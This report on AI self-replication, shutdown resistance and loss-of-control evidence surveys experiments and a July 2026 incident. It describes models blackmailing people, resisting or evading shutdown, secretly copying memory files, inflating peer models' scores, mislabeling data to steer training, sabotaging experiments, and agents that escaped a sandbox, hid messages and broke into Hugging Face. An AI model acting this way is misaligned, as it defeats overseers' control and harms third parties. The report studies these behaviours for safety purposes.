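The number of copies in the simulation doubles about every 53 minutes. If the copies are of Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two H100 chips, they would occupy 26,000 of these chips, all of them reachable and poorly defended. Each simulated copy also seems to attack as well as Opus, though the copies that Opus made in the experiment were of a weaker model.

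### What outside commentators made of it

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agent had carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks. Watkins thought that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were the more realistic worry, and that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs so much hardware. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" and saw the speed of improvement as the new development.

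Neither of them disputes the results, but they question who would use this ability and whether a large model could be moved unnoticed. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored corporate network would probably set off alarms. Palisade answers that organisations with GPUs routinely move large models, that its agents used several ways to transfer the files, and that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. The median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder. Both sides can be right, because a leading AI company has good reason to watch for its weights being copied out, while a university with a few GPU servers may not watch for such transfers at all.

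The point about hardware is strong for the largest models but weak for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, and still did better on this test than Qwen3.5-122B.

### A worm that needs few GPUs

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), mostly from the University of Toronto, showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that most of the machines an agent spreads to don't need a GPU. They built a *worm*, which is malware that spreads by copying itself between machines. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. They released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, only five of which counted as having GPUs. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their prompts to a copy of the model elsewhere. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of about 20 machines.

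Only 44% of the worm's individual attempts gained full control of the target. The worm still did well because its copies kept returning to the same targets and shared what they had found. Success rates per attempt, like Palisade's, are therefore a poor guide to what many persistent copies could achieve together.

The worm also had a lot of human help. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and the researchers supplied a library of hacking guidance and special tools for installing copies. The main runs did not test whether the worm could copy the model itself, because all the agents used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers operated. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts.

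Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the paper, has proposed denying an agent computing power, but the worm is designed to escape that remedy. It needs no account that a company could close, and if defenders clean some of the machines, copies elsewhere can keep running and break in again. In the experiments, the researchers could still cut off the shared pool, and they enforced containment from outside the simulated machines. This was a sensible precaution because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure.

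The experiments line up against the five steps as follows.

| Experiment | Obtaining the weights | Moving them | Finding hardware | Starting a copy | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Already available | To a place the model could already use | No | Yes | No |
| Black and colleagues | Yes, as a separate task | Yes, as a separate task | Yes, in simulated cloud services | Yes, as a separate task | Partly, as separate tasks |
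| Palisade | Already available | Yes | No, the prompt named the target | Yes | Only long enough to answer a test or start the next copy |
| Guan and colleagues | Already available | In a separate test | Yes, within one weak network | Yes, though the model itself only in a separate test | For up to seven days |

### Why copying falls short of autonomous replication

Copying a model's files requires the use of a machine for an hour, but autonomous replication has to continue indefinitely while people try to remove the copies. In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. The Fudan and Palisade experiments did not test either ability over a sustained period.

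A copy can pay for its computing power or steal it. Palisade estimates that renting one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to break even, and more to finance another copy. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B would need about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. These are modest sums for a competent remote worker or criminal. But an agent also needs a way to receive and spend money, and the identity check was the part of RepliBench that every model failed. AISI expected scores on it to rise substantially as image generation improved.

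A model that steals computing power doesn't need income, but it is harder for it to keep running because the owner may notice. A population of copies on stolen machines grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. For example, if owners remove each copy after 10 days, the population doubles with each generation when a copy finds a suitable new machine every 5 days, and halves when it finds one only every 20 days. Whether installation takes 50 minutes or 5 hours makes almost no difference. The supply of vulnerable GPU servers therefore matters much more than the speeds in Palisade's simulator, and none of these experiments measured that supply on the real internet.

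The worm's design loosens this limit because one stolen GPU can support agents on several ordinary machines. It also makes those agents easier to disable, since defenders can stop them by shutting down all the GPU machines they rely on, though finding scattered copies is a separate engineering problem.

### Later and stronger models

Public testing of replication has declined since models became better at it. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies treated autonomous replication as an ability that called for safeguards. OpenAI has since moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release, and Anthropic's 2026 policy drops it from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. No post that AISI listed between January and late October 2026 announces a new replication score.

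The best public evidence on the models of late 2026 is indirect and comes from hacking tests. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in replication too, they would have reached Opus 4.6's level on Palisade's test between June and September 2026, and unlike Opus, they could copy their own weights. This estimate extrapolates from a related skill, but nothing in Palisade's own results makes it look implausible.

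### Whether models try to copy themselves

Palisade told its agents to replicate, so its success rates don't measure whether a model would do so on its own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave 21 models practical jobs on a managed cluster of computers, such as keeping an online service fast as demand rose. An agent could do that by starting more copies of itself, though nobody told it to.

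Claude Sonnet 4 completed the job in all ten trials, making 20 new copies in total. Qwen2.5 72B also completed it every time, but made 66 copies and exceeded what the job required in every trial. A test of ability alone would have scored the two models equally. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies.

Starting too many copies with a tool the operator has provided is closer to waste than to escape. In a more informative variation on the experiment, the instructions still asked the agent to restore the service but forbade it to use any more of the cluster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials despite the ban, though never more than the job needed. An agent can evidently copy itself against instructions because copying helps with the task, without any wish to survive.

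Experiments designed to make a model try to escape have sometimes succeeded. Palisade's paper cites work in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the control condition. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. Whether a model tries to escape seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a low average rate is only mildly reassuring.

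Agents have since overstepped their limits in ways other than trying to copy themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a hacking test in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. These actions undercut the assumption that an agent will use a dangerous ability only when someone tells it to.

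OpenAI reports a large improvement on a similar problem. After the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, it built a test to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and gives the model's awareness of being tested as one reason for caution.

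### Well-defended networks

RepliBench included more realistic defences around the weights, and the models of early 2025 struggled to get past them. They also did badly at long attacks. In a simulated network with nine successive goals, described in AISI's December 2025 report, models rarely reached even the second or third. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 had by spring 2026 become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

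Hardened software has also become less of a barrier. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. The model found several flaws in a hardened operating system as well.

Besides running secure software, a data centre's staff can limit how much data leaves and watch for unusual transfers, and a leading model's weights make a file large enough to stand out. None of these experiments tested whether a closed model could copy its own weights out of a working data centre while a security team monitored it. The earlier illustration gave a 99% chance of successfully stopping a model that exists only on its developer's servers. That figure depends on how likely such an attempt would be to succeed.

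## Experiments on whether models resist shutdown or sway the people in charge

A model on its developer's servers is easy to stop only if somebody orders the stop and the order takes effect. An AI system could influence the people who give the order by persuading or threatening them, or by shaping the information they rely on, for instance by writing the reports they read. They could also grow attached to the system, even if it isn't trying to win them over. Once the order arrives, the system could ignore or obstruct it, which is the possibility researchers have tested most.

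Nearly all the evidence comes from artificial situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated none highly on how well its results would carry over to real use. It judged both self-preservation and persuasion "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability.

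### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems on an isolated computer. A model had to run a command to get each problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the machine down. The model could let this happen and leave its task unfinished, or disable the script and carry on. Palisade ran each version of the test 1,000 times per model and counted a run as resistance only if the model succeeded in preventing the shutdown.

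*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the 13 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. This is not very surprising, because Palisade had asked them to finish the problems and had given them no reason to value the shutdown more.

The runs with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown are more informative. When the instruction was in the user's message, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should accept the shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message gave this instruction priority over any other.

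BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication of the test and notes that models also resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a business normally puts its standing rules for a model. With the instruction there, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23% of Palisade's runs.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* later moved the test to a physical robot, though the researchers still staged the conflict. A model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions made this rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

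### The dispute over unclear instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models were mostly unsure which instruction took priority. They ran a close copy of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, under which the model counted as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when the prompt did not mention shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown.

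They then told the model that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model so that a newer one could replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers and so no longer conflicted with the task. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion about the instructions, since it often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

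In the BlueDot replication, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's clearer wording. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The clearer wording evidently makes resistance rare in this test, but nobody has shown that it makes resistance impossible.

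Palisade and DeepMind disagree less than the headlines suggested. Palisade's researchers accept that the models were largely trying to finish the task. According to Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown*, Palisade also suggested that "survival behavior" might explain some of the resistance, because models resisted more when told they would never run again. DeepMind saw no such effect, but only when the instructions left no doubt about priorities. Both findings could be right if the threat of permanent shutdown affects models only when their instructions leave them room to choose.

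A model that resists shutdown to finish a task is easier to correct than one that resists to preserve itself, because the operator can reword the task. But the operator has to foresee the conflict. In theory, an unfinished task is enough to give a model an incentive to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, and the models in these experiments had unfinished tasks.

Thorstad argues that the results give little support to fears of catastrophe. He points out that they come from one task in which nothing important was at stake, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance once the models had clear instructions. The first point is fair, but the second seems too generous to the other models, since o4-mini still resisted shutdown 23% of the time with an instruction in the system prompt.

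The test also put the shutdown script on a machine where the model could edit files. If an operator instead cuts off an agent at the inference server, the agent has no script to edit. Palisade's results are therefore better evidence about what models will try than about whether people can stop them, and they are a good reason to keep the shutdown mechanism where the agent can't reach it.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

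In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more ordinary conditions. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop, and noted how the model responded. Some requests were plain orders, while others came with news of an emergency elsewhere in the company or a warning that the task had used nearly all its budget. The model could check a request's digital signature to confirm whether it came from the operator. A model failed if it refused, tried to postpone the stop, or kept working.

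Across 63,000 tests, the failure rate was 0.8% on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on each of the three. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
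|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database that the agent read while working. Stopping was a mistake in this case because anyone able to edit the file could have written the request. Without a signature check, Claude Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests but also 23% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of either kind. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is giving the order. Giving the models a way to verify the order removed much of the problem for most of them.

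The check did not prevent every failure. In the recorded developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after it had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished, and Kimi K3 treated one warning about its budget as a reason to work faster. Palisade found similar behavior at a far higher rate, but the two tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress.

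Even a low failure rate can matter at scale. If an operator asked 10,000 agents to stop and 0.3% didn't, the operator would have to stop about 30 of them by other means.

The developer sessions are among the more realistic material in this field. AI judges asked to spot tests gave them an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for records of genuine use. But the researchers blocked every command the models tried to run in the two sets of standard tasks, so those results cover only a model's first response to a request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it had manipulated its operator into never making such a request.

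### Blackmail

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 is the best-known experiment on whether models make threats. In its main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email reads messages showing that it is about to be replaced and that the man responsible for the decision is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the five, at 79%.

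The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in normal use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

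Still, accepting replacement was one of the two options, and the models usually rejected it. In another version, Anthropic gave them no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most of them chose blackmail anyway, so a conflict between the task and the shutdown can't fully explain these results, though it might explain those of Palisade's test.

When Anthropic later investigated the cause, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had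 a name other than Claude.

In the first attempt, training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked just as well.

A low score on the blackmail test is now hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. At least some of its good behaviour seems to depend on recognising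 that it is being tested.

There has been one well-publicised case of an agent pressuring a real person. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Nobody was trying to shut the agent down, but the volunteer had authority over whether its work went ahead, so the case is closer to real oversight than any of the blackmail experiments.

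Lynch and colleagues wrote a simulation inspired by this case and added a shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator ordered one. In one run, it instead saved its memory files to a public site and asked readers to copy them. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and secretly made another copy. This is a single transcript from a search for bad behaviour, so it shows that such a response is possible but not how common it is.

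### Persuasion

Large experiments on persuasion mostly concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved it by about 16. Special training and better prompts increased persuasiveness much more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. The models persuaded largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds, as its title states, that models are more persuasive than skilled people.

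These participants were real people, but changing a survey respondent's opinion is weak evidence that a system could persuade a trained overseer. Someone answering a survey about an unfamiliar policy has little reason to resist a good argument and loses nothing by changing their mind. An overseer knows the system could be misleading them, can check logs and test results, and may need colleagues to agree. The experiments also measured what people said they believed, whereas an overseer has to make a decision.

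In some ways, an overseer is more exposed to the model's influence than a survey participant is. A participant talks to the model for a few minutes, while an overseer may work with it every day for months. It may also be enough for the model to persuade the overseer to wait for one more test, without convincing them that it is safe.

A small amount of persuasion does the most harm when stopping the system has already become difficult and disruptive. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could lower an overseer's estimate of the danger by 9 percentage points. In the earlier example of a model that exists only on its developer's servers, a stop was worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger. An overseer whose estimate fell from 30% to 21% would still order a stop. Once copies had spread and people depended on the system, the threshold was 60%, so an overseer whose estimate fell from 65% to 56%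 would let the system run.

One of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to persuasion inside an organisation. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company had overstated a safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. It then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, told her how outsiders were relying on the false result, and helped her word a public question about it. It also warned her of the risks and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career.

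The model's concern was legitimate, so this case is less sinister than blackmail. But after accepting management's decision, the model worked around it through an employee. Another AI played the employee, so we can't tell from the transcript whether a real employee would have cooperated.

### Models that protect other models

Developers increasingly use one model to evaluate another, which makes the evaluating model one of the overseers. In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California tested whether models would evaluate another model honestly when a bad result meant that model would be shut down. The researchers did not ask the evaluating models to protect it.

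Fortune (2026) reports that some models inflated another model's scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Others disabled the shutdown setting, or moved the other model's weights to a different server to save them from deletion. Some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching.

According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, might have a general aversion to harming others, or might even feel "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication with five models confirmed that models were more protective of a partner with whom they had a good working history. But it casts doubt on the solidarity explanation, because four of the models were about as protective when the partner was a human employee who would lose their job. The replication used only 50 runs per condition, and one model's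 rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The companies, files and partners in these tests were all fictional, but the tests cover a way of obstructing a shutdown that the tests of self-preservation miss. A model might accept its own shutdown and still give people false reasons to keep another model running.

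### Information that comes from AI

Overseers come to depend on AI for information mainly because they have too much to read. A group of agents can produce more code in a day than their supervisors can check, so the supervisors have a second model review it. A third model may monitor the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones, and a fourth may summarise the flags. The person with authority to order a stop might then read only the summary. Each step saves work and may well catch problems that a tired person would miss, but together they leave the person in charge with little evidence that is independent of the models.

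Experiments have found that people trust AI output too much. In a 2023 Stanford study by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Expertise only partly protects against this. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group got 82% right when the suggested rating was correct, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group got only 20% right when the suggestion was wrong. Because the radiologists were doing the work they were trained for, the study is better evidence about overseers than an opinion survey, although reading a scan is very different from judging whether an AI system is dangerous.

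Those errors were accidental or planted by the researchers. Lynch and colleagues studied whether models would supply false information because they cared about the result. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The models had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. They were told in the prompt that transcripts labeled "no" would be used as negative examples in training, to discourage such refusals in future models.

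Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases when the correct label would have discouraged refusals. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% and Claude Mythos Preview's from 86% to 17%. The transcripts were the same, so the models evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training, a motive that appeared explicitly in some models' written reasoning.

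Stricter definitions reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23% or less, and many of the models then declined to answer, which Anthropic permits. When the researchers kept the looser definitions and added an explicit option to decline, the models mostly declined, but some still gave the wrong label in up to 27% of cases. Four models from other companies had much lower error rates on the original test, from 1% to 14%, but this comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly.

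In another simulation, an agent at an AI company disagreed with a training experiment it had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. The other 11 models interfered secretly in one of 220 runs, though many interfered openly. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it could behave differently in real work.

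An AI reviewer is a weaker safeguard if it shares the agent's objections. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, sabotage gets past both only 1% of the time, but if they excuse the same acts for the same reasons, it can get past both 10% of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn of this combination, in which one model sabotages work and another declines to report it, but they have found the two behaviours only separately and in simulations. Their research also relies on AI. One model conducted the simulated conversations and another counted the failures, although the researchers read the main transcripts themselves. The simulations don't show how well companies' real monitoring systems work.

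### Attachment

Experiments on a model's behaviour can't detect the third kind of influence, because people may become attached to a model that follows every request to stop and never tries to persuade anyone. Its overseers might still hesitate to shut it down because they like working with it or feel they owe it something. Testing for this would mean studying the overseers, for example by comparing how quickly people order a stop after a day with a system and after six months. None of the experiments described here did that. The clearest signs of attachment come from the public, such as users' protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but those users had no authority over the decision.

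## Evidence from inside AI companies: the July 2026 incident and outside inspections

Researchers staged most of the experiments described so far and knew what to look for. Overseers inside a company have to spot a problem among thousands of ordinary events and decide whether it justifies stopping the system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The tests were about as easy to stop as such work gets, since the models ran on OpenAI's own servers and no customer depended on them. OpenAI still took almost eight weeks after the first clear signs of trouble to halt the tests.

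### What the agents were doing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access.

The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They all had access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and they worked out how to leave each other messages on it. They then used previously unknown flaws to make the server relay their requests to the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login details, and used these and further flaws to take control of some of the company's servers.

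*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened on the message board. Two of the three researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it used only for internal research. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

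The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. As in Palisade's shutdown tests, the agents needed no motive beyond finishing the task. Some agents refused to take part and gave ethical reasons, but over 90% of those active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

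### From the first signs to the stop

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent doing so and using the message board. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the agents. On-call staff advise that a stop isn't necessary. |
| July 5 | After the package server crashes, OpenAI takes it offline, then rebuilds it. |
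| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on July 13. |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security alert starts the investigation that leads to the stop. |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to halt the ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

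Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI decided to stop the agents. On June 27 the responders already knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board. OpenAI would have lost little more than the results of one test by stopping the run, so even a slight suspicion should have been enough reason to stop it. Perhaps the responders didn't find the activity suspicious because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

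The information was also scattered. One team noticed the message board in late May, but a different group handled the server crash in July, and the leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI has accepted that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

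Hugging Face cut the agents off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced those login details after its own investigation.

A partial stop had happened by accident a week earlier. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but couldn't determine what it was. The intrusion might have gone further if those agents had kept running.

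After the alert on July 19, responders took about five and a half hours to begin halting the runs. During that time, agents took over a machine underlying the package server, gained administrator control of a research cluster, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used the credentials to interfere with the monitoring, though a system trying to avoid being stopped would have had good reason to. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. These agents could do a great deal of damage in half a day, which would be a fast response time against most human intruders.

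The incident shows that a leading company with a professional security team can take weeks to notice such behaviour, even when the agents make little effort to hide from people. The delay would presumably have been longer if the agents had been trying to stay hidden. This is only one incident, so we can't infer from it how long developers usually take. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the stop itself.

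### Why the first repair failed

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI's responders removed the shared password, blocked the flaw the agents had used to gain administrator access, and replaced the server. This also erased the agents' message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had built another board using a different method.

OpenAI had trained the experimental model during the weeks when the first board was in use. It later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and that the more serious cases became more common as one of the training runs went on. Replacing the server removed the messages but not the tendency to improvise, which was in the model's weights. Until OpenAI stopped using those weights, new agents were likely to look for another way to communicate.

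The agents also show that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it belongs to. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents set up automatic messages that would send information to the board after their runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. Halting every agent that ran on the first model would have left that material for others to find.

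Besides ending processes, the responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and started to rebuild an entire cluster along with its database and storage. Stopping the agents in June would probably have required much less of this work.

### Whether the weights left OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any weights leaving the company, but it doesn't explicitly say that none did. The agents ran code and stored files on other companies' machines, while the models directing this work apparently stayed on OpenAI's servers. The program they installed on Hugging Face's machines fetched its instructions from the agents, so halting the agents would have cut off new instructions. OpenAI could therefore still end the attack from its own side, even though the agents had reached several outside systems.

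It is hard to say how close the agents came to being able to copy a model. They used the package server to bring a 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's environment, and OpenAI mentions no alarm. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model described earlier, are nearly 700 times as large, at 500 gigabytes, and a stolen model would have to be moved out of the environment, not into it. The agents also had no reason to look for weights, which wouldn't have helped with their tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether the systems they took over could have given them access to any model's weights.

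The incident is therefore only loose evidence about the 99% chance of success assumed earlier for stopping a model that exists only on its developer's servers. These agents had weeks, so a model trying to get its weights out might also have weeks to make repeated attempts. But nobody has seen such an attempt against OpenAI's defences, and we can't estimate from this incident how often one would work.

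### What the stop cost

Halting the experimental model caused OpenAI little disruption. Only a small number of its staff used the model, which was never meant for release, and OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or on its products. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked the weights away. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It overlooked one rarely used checkpoint until July 29, ten days after the alert, which shows that even a company searching its own servers can miss a copy.

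Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the chip rental prices implied by Palisade's estimates, that would pay for all OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 for between half an hour and four hours.

The delay to other research was a much larger loss. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* for the company's latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, according to its *The Hugging Face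 incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says the work came at significant cost, but gives no total. Monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

The incident was one reason for the delay. Another was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI would have needed stronger security for Astra in any case, so attributing the whole delay to the July stop would overstate the stop's effect. Nearly all of the delay the stop did cause came from making research safe enough to resume, rather than from switching something off.

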